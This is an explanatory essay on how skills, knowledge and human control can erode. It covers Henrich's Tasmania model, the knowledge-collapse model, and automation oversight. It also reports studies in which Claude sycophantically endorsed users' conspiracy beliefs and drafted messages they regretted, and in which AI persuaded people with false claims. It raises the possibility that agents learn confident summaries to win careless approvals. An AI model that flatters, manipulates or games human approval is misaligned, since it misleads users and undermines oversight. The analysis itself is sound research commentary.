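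People may fail to keep a skill even when they badly need it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) retells a case that the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described in 1912. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in northern Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century, the islanders had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. They had the materials for better boats, and it is hard to believe that they had no use for them. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost the skill of canoe-building and later began to recover it, though their new canoes were cruder. Henrich concedes that Rivers's evidence is too thin to establish what caused these losses.

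### Tasmania after the land bridge

Henrich developed his explanation for a larger and better-documented case, Tasmania. People probably reached the island on foot from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn-bark canoes.

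Henrich acknowledges that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools. Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. The Tasmanians probably lost cold-weather clothing as well, since their ancestors seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Fish bones also disappear from the sites by 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has argued that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that his argument does not depend on fishing.

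Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools improved somewhat. Henrich therefore rejects the archaeologist Rhys Jones's description of a "slow strangulation of the mind". In his model, Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and he tries to explain why one group would lose its hardest skills while keeping or improving its easier ones.

In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount, α. But learners vary, by an amount that β measures, and occasionally one of them surpasses the original through luck or a useful mistake. The following generation then copies her. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. Henrich derives this formula for each generation:

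change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, ln N is its natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a constant from the statistical distribution he assumes. Average skill falls whenever N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β can be read as the difficulty of the skill. It is high when learners usually fall well short of the expert and rarely differ much from one another.

For an imaginary skill with an α/β of 7, the threshold is about 616 learners. With 2,000 learners, average skill rises by 1.18β per generation, and with 400 it falls by 0.43β. For a second imaginary skill with an α/β of 8, the threshold is about 1,670. The table shows the change per generation for both skills, in units of β.

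| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.43 | −1.43 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 2,000 | +1.18 | +0.18 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

A society that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at the easier skill but gradually loses the harder one, which is roughly the pattern Henrich sees in Tasmania. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, excludes children, and halves the rest because men and women did different work. This leaves about 1,000 learners for any given skill, or 800 if older people are also excluded. A group of that size can, by his formula, maintain skills with a ratio of up to roughly 7.3 to 7.5.

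Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, each added learner helps less than the last. Each time α/β goes up by one, the society needs about 2.7 times as many learners to keep the skill. So a society's most difficult skills could be at risk while it still has far more people than it needs to keep its easier ones.

The model also suggests why the Tasmanians did not permanently regain the skills they had lost. Henrich expects that talented individuals reinvented them from time to time, but too few people were available to copy their work well, so the skills faded again. He thinks pure chance is a worse explanation, because random losses would not be concentrated among the most complex tools and could later be reversed.

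Some archaeologists have proposed that the Tasmanians had good reasons to give up these tools. Grease and ochre may have protected them from the weather better than clothing, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder maritime climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animal. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and remained in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the climate made all these tools useless, but it doesn't establish that population size explains the difference.

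### Objections to Henrich's model

The most detailed criticism is by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They first object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. When the critics simulated a society where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, population size no longer had the effect Henrich describes.

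They also doubt that a society would respond to declining skill by switching to simpler tools. People could practise more, since skill depends heavily on practice, or they could accept the decline. The critics imagine a group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90. If disease has made the group smaller, 90 may be plenty, and the group has no reason to abandon its nets.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. Henrich had already considered learning from parents in his original paper. If people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by the share of the time they copy the best. This slows change but doesn't move the threshold. The effect disappears only if nobody ever learns from anyone more skilled than their parents, and the reply cites evidence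 that foragers do learn from such people, including great hunters.

I think this mostly answers the first objection, but it doesn't show how fast a society would lose its skills. If people learned from the best only a tenth of the time, the decline would take ten times as long, giving them ten times as long to respond.

The evidence from real societies is mixed. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) bases its conclusion on data from Tasmania, Arctic hunter-gatherers and fishing groups in Oceania. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. A later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, found that more than two-thirds of the tests so far had failed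 to support a link between population size and tool complexity. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does.

Henrich and colleagues respond that many of these tests measured the wrong population. Their theory concerns everyone who exchanges knowledge, so a small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups developed more skill at unfamiliar tasks. Their objection to the tests is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can count who exchanged knowledge with whom thousands of years ago.

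The Tasmanian case remains disputed. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), a summary of the critics' paper, states that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the model's predictions. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argue that little depends on this one case. The experiments and the mathematics make it plausible that a small pool of learners can lose a difficult skill, but it is less clear that this happened in Tasmania.

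The formula doesn't clearly predict that AI would lead to loss. AI could reduce N if fewer people had a reason to learn a skill, and it could reduce β if everyone learned from the same chatbot and made the same mistakes. But it could also lower α by teaching well, and recordings already let learners study experts they will never meet. More fundamentally, the islanders presumably wanted good canoes and could no longer make them, whereas people with capable AI may stop learning because they no longer see the need. A model of that would have to include why people make the effort to learn.

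### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) provides such a model. It distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of a person's own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a brief from the MIT research centre that published the model, gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares and bonds work, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will want the money.

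The argument relies on three assumptions. First, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. In the main version of the model, knowledge of one's own situation is worth nothing without general knowledge, much as a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms may be unable to treat her if he doesn't understand the disease. Second, the same effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault fixes her own system and also learns something that would help others. Third, she is rewarded only for the fix. Her contribution to general knowledge is such a small part of the total that she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

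AI then starts giving people accurate advice about their own situations. They put less effort into learning because the advice already gives them most of what they wanted from it. This choice is sensible for each of them and leaves them better off in the short run. But they also add less to the common stock of general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world changes. For example, new diseases appear and old financial rules stop applying.

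The stock, X, measures how precisely the community knows the general facts. From one generation to the next it changes as follows:

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + new knowledge) + rate of change in the world

The amount of new knowledge equals the effort per person, times the number of people who share what they learn, times the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields. In an example with invented numbers, the world changes at a rate of 0.1 and people add 5 units of new knowledge per generation, which holds the stock of knowledge steady at 5. If AI leads them to add only 2 units per generation, the stock drops to about 4.1 in the next generation and would eventually settle near 3.6.

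The stock of general knowledge may not settle there, though, because people have less reason to learn about their own situations when general knowledge is poor. They put in less effort, which shrinks the stock further. Whether this decline stops depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward for learning falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about 1% when the elasticity is 1 and by about 5% when it is 5.

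Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value of the elasticity is 4. When the stock of knowledge is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to its square, so half the stock needs a quarter of the effort. The effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves their effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock shrinks towards zero.

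With an elasticity above 4, a society can therefore end up in either of two lasting conditions, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. The outcome depends on whether its general knowledge starts above or below a tipping point, which rises as AI becomes more accurate. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge dwindles to nothing however much there was at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

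With an elasticity below 4, there is no such trap. More accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but for any given level of accuracy the stock of knowledge settles above zero. In both cases, people's long-run welfare can rise as AI becomes more accurate, but past some point it falls.

Sharing knowledge more widely works in the opposite direction. It raises the stock of knowledge, encourages people to learn, and lets society tolerate more accurate AI before it collapses. But the benefit is limited, much as in Henrich's model, because the accuracy that a very large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

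Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and their working paper has not been peer-reviewed. They do not estimate how likely collapse is or when it would happen. They also do not claim that AI makes individuals less intelligent, since the people in their model could learn as well as ever if they had a reason to.

### Is knowledge collapse likely?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) wrote *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* partly to correct social media posts that treated the model as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. They think the underlying problem is real, because people who learn something useful to others usually aren't paid for that benefit. But they argue that collapse depends on several doubtful assumptions.

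Their most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which probably also varies between fields. Doctors and engineers have to qualify, can lose their licences and may be sued for mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where years of compulsory training set a minimum level of learning. By this reasoning, collapse is more likely in fields where people learn only to finish the task in front of them and nobody checks what they know.

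Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how people's public contributions change as AI spreads from one firm or region to another. This would be useful, but it wouldn't directly show whether the elasticity is above the critical value of 4. That value refers to how strongly effort responds to its reward, whereas they define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI's accuracy. They acknowledge that such a study would not recover the model's underlying parameter.

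They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has added a great deal to what biologists know. This is a strong objection to the main version of the model, in which AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but Acemoglu and colleagues also examine two versions in which it does. In one, AI helps people pool what they have learned. General knowledge still dwindles as AI becomes extremely accurate, provided pooling doesn't improve too quickly. In the other, AI generates general knowledge by itself, and the total never falls to zero.

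In that second version, more accurate advice still reduces the stock of general knowledge, but only because AI's accuracy and its discoveries are separate quantities in the model. If the progress that improved AI's advice also led it to discover more, general knowledge might grow. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal mathematical proofs, but they are more doubtful about fields where checking is slow or expensive. So the danger seems greatest where AI gives good individual advice but cannot easily test general claims.

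The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence of a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about topics that ChatGPT handles well.

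This fits the model's first step, in which people share less of what they learn, but it doesn't establish that programmers collectively know less. They may have moved their discussions to private chats or company websites, and many of the missing questions may have been repeats of ones already answered. The old answers also remain online. If the model is right, the damage should appear gradually, as software changes and nobody posts solutions to the new problems.

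People may also put the time they save to good use. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism would fail if people generally spent that time on harder problems and shared the results. Another test they propose is whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. A decline would matter in practice, but looking for one isn't a good test of the formal model, which treats AI's accuracy as fixed. In that model, the advice stays accurate but becomes useless because no one has the general knowledge to act on it.

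Their historical objection is that people have often feared new tools for thinking. Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and later generations worried about printing and the internet, yet collective knowledge grew. This record is a reason to be sceptical of such predictions in general, but it is less reassuring about AI than it would be about another way of storing text. Kallel and El Louadi note that earlier tools mostly stored and spread the results of people's reasoning, while AI agents can do some of the reasoning.

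Even if collapse were likely, one proposed remedy would be hard to carry out. In the model, a regulator could prevent collapse by making AI's advice less accurate. The Stone Center brief describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company wants to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it. They prefer the other remedy, helping people share and check knowledge.

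The design of that sharing matters, however. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems that each pool knowledge from one community or topic with a single system that pools everything. In its model, replacing the specialised systems with the single one makes people's learning worse in at least one respect. If everyone consults the same chatbot, a large society may therefore pool knowledge less well than its size suggests.

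### Who will train the next experts?

The knowledge-collapse model leaves out teachers. In the model, each generation makes its decisions once and is replaced, and knowledge passes on only through the common stock. Robbins makes this the central objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, arguing that real generations overlap, that anthropologists have long recognised the importance of older people, and that including them would change the model's conclusions about stability.

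Older experts could slow a collapse. A senior doctor who trained before AI could keep teaching for decades, even if her younger colleagues had stopped contributing much to medical knowledge. But she can pass on her tacit knowledge only if someone works alongside her long enough to learn it, and AI may remove the job where that would have happened.

Ide (2025), as summarised by Acemoglu and colleagues, models how automation can interrupt the passing of skills between generations. Beginners learn tacit skills from experts while doing simple tasks. If firms automate those tasks, beginners can lose that chance to learn, which can reduce long-term growth. Each firm also has a reason to let others do the training, because a beginner it trains may move to a competitor.

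This is never-skilling on the scale of a profession. It can happen even if experienced workers keep their skills or improve, as the senior patent lawyers did, unlike the juniors, when they worked with an AI drafting assistant. It also doesn't require an elasticity above 4 or a shrinking stock of published knowledge. So I think a modern society is more likely to lose know-how through a shortage of trained successors than through the complete collapse in the model.

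This kind of loss is also easier to prevent. A profession can require trainees to do some work without AI, or pay experts to teach, as long as it acts before its experts retire.

### Did human brains shrink as people shared knowledge?

Researchers also dispute whether sharing knowledge changed human brains. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and estimated that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, after a long period of growth. They compared humans with ants and suggested that people had come to rely on the group's knowledge, so each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy.

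Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) re-examined the data and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the past century or so, and very few dated from the period when the shrinkage supposedly began. Those few came from distant parts of the world where complex societies had emerged at different times, so a single worldwide date would be surprising even if the explanation were right. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, and that when and why remain open questions.

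Even if brains did shrink, this would be weak evidence about the effects of AI. Natural selection works over many generations, while AI could affect what people learn within a few years. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability, and we can't tell from a skull what its owner knew how to do. The ants are at best an analogy, since the ants in a colony are close relatives and most of them don't reproduce.

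The proposed date also fits poorly with a decline in know-how. Three thousand years ago, people in several parts of the world were writing, building cities and working iron. If their brains were shrinking, their societies were gaining know-how at the same time.

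## When do people stop making their own decisions?

People stop making their own decisions when they habitually accept what an AI suggests without asking whether they agree, let it decide what matters to them, or approve actions they don't understand. They can do any of this without losing their skills, so experiments that measure skill can't detect whether people have stopped making their own decisions.

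Researchers have only begun to measure this kind of loss. A study of 1.5 million conversations with an AI assistant found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand, though people tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The worry is much older in jobs that involve supervising machines, where people get little practice at the work they may suddenly have to take over.

### Sensible deference

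Relying on someone else's judgment is often wise. A patient who takes the dose her pharmacist recommends keeps her agency because she has good reason to think he knows more than she does, would probably find out if he were often wrong, and is using his advice to get something she wants. Her agency would be in more doubt if she kept following his advice however badly it turned out, or if she started asking him whether to leave her husband, a question his training doesn't qualify him to answer.

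Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how a patient understands his own health, so she could easily override his wishes. His wishes prevail only if she acts in what he considers his best interest, which is partly why the medical profession trains doctors in ethics. Someone who asks an AI assistant about every symptom gives it similar influence without the protection of that training.

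*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people hand over their judgment gradually, in small exchanges that they experience only as convenience. A driver who accepts a route from her phone doesn't feel that she has given anything up. The theory predicts that after enough of these exchanges, people lose confidence in their own judgment and find uncertainty harder to bear, so taking a decision back becomes unpleasant. Margondai and colleagues don't claim that the underlying ability is gone for good, since people relearn things faster than they first learned them. But a pilot or doctor who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to relearn.

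Their last prediction is that people will come to prefer being dependent. They offer no new data for any of their predictions, and this one would be especially hard to test, because a person who is happy to rely on an assistant may simply have found that it gives good advice. Seeing what she chose after several weeks of deciding for herself would be more informative.

### The Claude study

The January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, is the first large attempt to measure what happens to people's judgment in ordinary conversations with an AI. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

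- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments don't reflect her own values; or
- her actions are out of line with her values.

The word "situationally" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner can understand his position and act on his values within it, and a millionaire can be thoroughly deceived. A conversation with an AI disempowers someone if it moves them in any of the three directions.

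Disempowerment by this definition is not quite the same as losing agency. A person who believes a wrong statistic because her assistant made a mistake is slightly disempowered, but she is still making up her own mind. Sharma and colleagues argue, however, that repeated cases compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in circumstances shaped by those beliefs.

A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm: whether a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, or whether the person was handing moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For moral judgment,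 "severe" meant that a user systematically relied on the AI to decide what was right and wrong.

The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgments or decisions were rarer, though each type occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

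The rate also depends heavily on what people use the assistant for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, and so did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An assistant that people used mainly for personal advice would presumably have a much higher overall rate.

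In the worst conversations, Claude mostly went along with people. It agreed with elaborate stories about surveillance and persecution, and this flattering agreement was far more common than making things up. When people asked whether they were in the wrong, it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote romantic messages ready to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait. Users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts and seldom argued with them, which is closer to people giving up their decisions than to an AI taking them.

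Some users evidently acted on Claude's responses. Signs of this appeared in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, typically complaining that "it wasn't me."

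### What a transcript can't reveal

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They looked at single conversations, so they missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it. They found no cases in which people had demonstrably adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, but they could have identified such a case only if the person had noticed it and told Claude.

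The rates could also be too high. More than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of people's ratings, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "severe" would pass where a person had said "moderate". When something is this rare, even a very good classifier can produce many false alarms. If Claude wrongly found signs of harm in one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

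A more basic problem is that transcripts don't show what people would have done without the AI. A woman whose assistant calls her boyfriend a narcissist might have heard the same from her sister. Experiments can help. In one by Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, people who consulted a flattering AI about a real quarrel became less willing to repair the relationship. In another, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), an opinionated writing assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their writing. These results make it more likely that the AI caused some of what the Claude study observed, but they don't show how much.

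Anthropic was also studying its own product, Claude. Two of the study's four authors work there, and Claude models did the rating. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't check them. However, many of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, and the researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own assistants. The rates may not hold for those assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

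### Why people might not object

People can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, moral judgments or actions. But people who showed signs of having acted against their values or judgment gave much lower ratings than average, often because they regretted it. People who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, since they didn't know the beliefs were false.

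Companies use people's preferences to train their assistants. An assistant trained to maximise approval might learn to flatter people and decide for them, without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model favoured. Disempowering answers were about as common among the favoured answers as among all the answers, so this model did little either to push the assistant towards taking over people's judgment or to prevent it.

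Margondai and colleagues see a similar danger in commercial AI. They answer the objection that people also feared writing and calculators by pointing out two differences. Companies often design AI products to keep people engaged, whereas nobody designed a calculator to maximise the time people spent with it. A personalised assistant also learns more about its user as the user gets less practice at deciding. They accept that the second difference disappears if the assistant remembers nothing about its users.

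People may also like these conversations because they like to defer, and some of them may be right to. Someone in the middle of a divorce may be glad to have a letter written for her, and may be no worse off for it. Sharma and colleagues leave this possibility open. But the ratings make it doubtful that users' complaints would alert a company to the problem.

They also looked at more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but they couldn't establish why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have bothered to rate simple failures, so conversations about personal troubles made up more of the sample.

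### Does persuasion take away agency?

Claude mostly agreed with people in the conversations above, but people can also instruct an AI to change someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants to compare the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and win £1,000 bonuses.

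AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and debaters. Conversations with the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points compared with a control conversation, and AI shifted them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Some debaters then practised against the same AI and saw what it would have said at key moments, but they were still about four points less persuasive than it was.

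In the last experiment, participants talked either to an AI (Claude Opus 4.6) or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages had fewer than 60 words and took over a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

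Persuasion alone doesn't show that anyone has lost agency. A person who changes her mind because of a good argument is using her judgment, and a participant who gave 50 pence to a charity after learning what the money could do presumably meant to give it.

Some other results are more troubling. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation was nearly unrelated to whether they felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who changes her mind after hearing 37 claims in 15 minutes, with no chance to check them, is deferring to the speaker without any way to know whether he deserves it, much like the patient who can't find out whether her pharmacist's advice is wrong.

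The effects of a single conversation also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

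Daily conversations might change attitudes more, but these experiments didn't include them. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people outside a survey may not sit through 14 minutes of argument. Attitude scores also don't show whether people would keep their new view after learning how the AI had produced it, which would be a better test of agency. The study does establish that whoever directs such a system has a cheap and effective way to influence people, which may matter more for collective control than for individual agency.

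### Bainbridge and the machine operator

A common answer to worries about automation is to keep a person in charge who can step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is harder than it sounds. She argued that automating industrial plants could add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them.

Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018) reprints a passage by Lisanne Bainbridge, whom pilots still quote, about designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them from the system. She points out that these designers' own mistakes are a major source of trouble. The designers also leave operators with an arbitrary set of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and may give little thought to helping operators do them.

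One of the operator's tasks is to watch the machine and take over if it fails. She needs the cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong and the manual skill to bring the process back under control. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Skills like this deteriorate without use, and the machine now does the work that used to maintain them, so the operator gets less practice the more reliable it is. Because the machine also handles the easy cases, she has to step in when the situation is unusual and she is out of practice.

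In this argument, the loss of skill leads to a loss of agency. The operator still has the authority to overrule the machine, and may fully intend to use it, but she no longer has the skill to use it effectively.

Automation can make a plant safer even as its human supervisor becomes nearly useless. To take an invented example, suppose that a machine fails once in every 100 runs and an alert operator catches 90% of the failures, which leaves one uncaught failure in 1,000 runs. If a better machine fails once in 10,000 runs and the operator, now badly out of practice, catches only 10% of the failures, there is one uncaught failure in about 11,000 runs. Bainbridge's argument is strongest against plans that rely on human supervision as the main safeguard, or that expect people to choose what the machine does as well as catch its faults.

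### Approving the work of AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which often ask users to approve actions in the middle of a task. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require that people be able to monitor and override high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this oversight is necessary, but argue that using and overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires.

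In some ways the user of an AI agent has a harder job than Bainbridge's operator. She has to follow the agent's plans, reasoning and use of other software, and the agent generates all this faster than she can read it. She also usually wants the task finished, and each request for approval delays it. After enough requests, she may click "approve" without paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". In a study they cite, even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

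Careless approval could also affect how agents are trained. If developers count each approval as a success and train on it, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those. The next users would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it happening.

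Their evidence is strongest for the claim that people supervise AI agents badly and weaker for the claim that supervising makes people worse over time. For the second claim, they rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on the study that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays, which is only indirect evidence about ability.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how much to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. This answer is reasonable for now, but if agents changed more slowly, people might well learn which approvals deserve their attention.

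The workplace scenarios in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* suggest that keeping a worker involved may not be enough to preserve skills and oversight. The paper used an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to write scenarios for 2,078 real job tasks. In 21.3% of the scenarios (1,782), workers lose skills or stop overseeing the AI agent, which the paper calls capability erosion. The agent assists a worker in 97% of these cases and replaces one in only 3%.

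These percentages describe imagined scenarios, not observed harms. Forty-five workers reviewed a sample from their own occupations and rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility on average, but plausible events may still be rare. The 97% is also less surprising than it looks, because once an agent has replaced a worker, nobody is left in that task whose judgment could fade, and the harm would more naturally count as a lost job. The scenarios are most useful as a list of things for employers to watch for. Most of those about capability erosion are of limited severity, which fits a loss that builds up slowly without causing alarm.

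Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep supervisors alert. A supervisor could write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, which would stop her from anchoring on it. Companies could ask for approval only when an action has serious consequences, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't also profit from it. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether supervisors catch them. Repeating that test over months would help show whether oversight degrades the overseer or whether people are just tired.

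Most of these measures take time, and monitoring supervisors can turn into surveillance of staff. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI. If a company leaves the choice to its users, they may therefore switch the safeguards off.

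## How could people lose control of economies and states without an AI takeover?

People could lose control of their economies and states if the institutions that now depend on people came to depend on AI instead. A government needs its citizens' taxes, a company needs staff and customers, and a newspaper needs writers and readers, so each has to give people some of what they want. If AI did most of the work, people might keep their votes, shares and legal rights but be able to change less and less by using them.

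Kulveit and colleagues published the best-known version of this argument in January 2025. It is a forecast based mostly on evidence from the history of aristocrats, kings and oil-rich states. One of its most thorough critics is Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how a small group might use AI to seize power. He accepts that AI could leave most people with much less influence but doubts it would leave everyone with less, because somebody would still own the AI and tell it what to do.

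### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI that can fill these roles better or more cheaply removes much of that need.
3. Competition rewards the companies, governments and media that delegate most to AI, so even reluctant ones come under pressure to do it.
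4. When people lose influence in one of these areas, they become less able to defend it in the others.
5. People could therefore lose collective control in small steps, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system tries to take it from them.

People control institutions deliberately when they vote, sue or shop elsewhere. They also have influence that they rarely need to exercise. A health minister can ignore a petition from nurses, but he still has to pay them enough to keep them. If hospitals no longer needed nurses, he could let them leave, and they could only petition him.

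The argument allows for institutions that cause harm. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, acknowledges in its profile of the problem that states fight wars and industries pollute. But people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived, which suggests these systems have served them on the whole.

The same profile illustrates the pressure to delegate with the example of a company board. The directors would have felt more powerful than ever when the company first adopted AI and overtook its rivals. When they later try to change direction against the AI's advice, the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. They can still overrule it again, but shareholders will probably replace them if they do. The directors lose control because the AI is good at its job, without it deceiving anyone or seizing anything.

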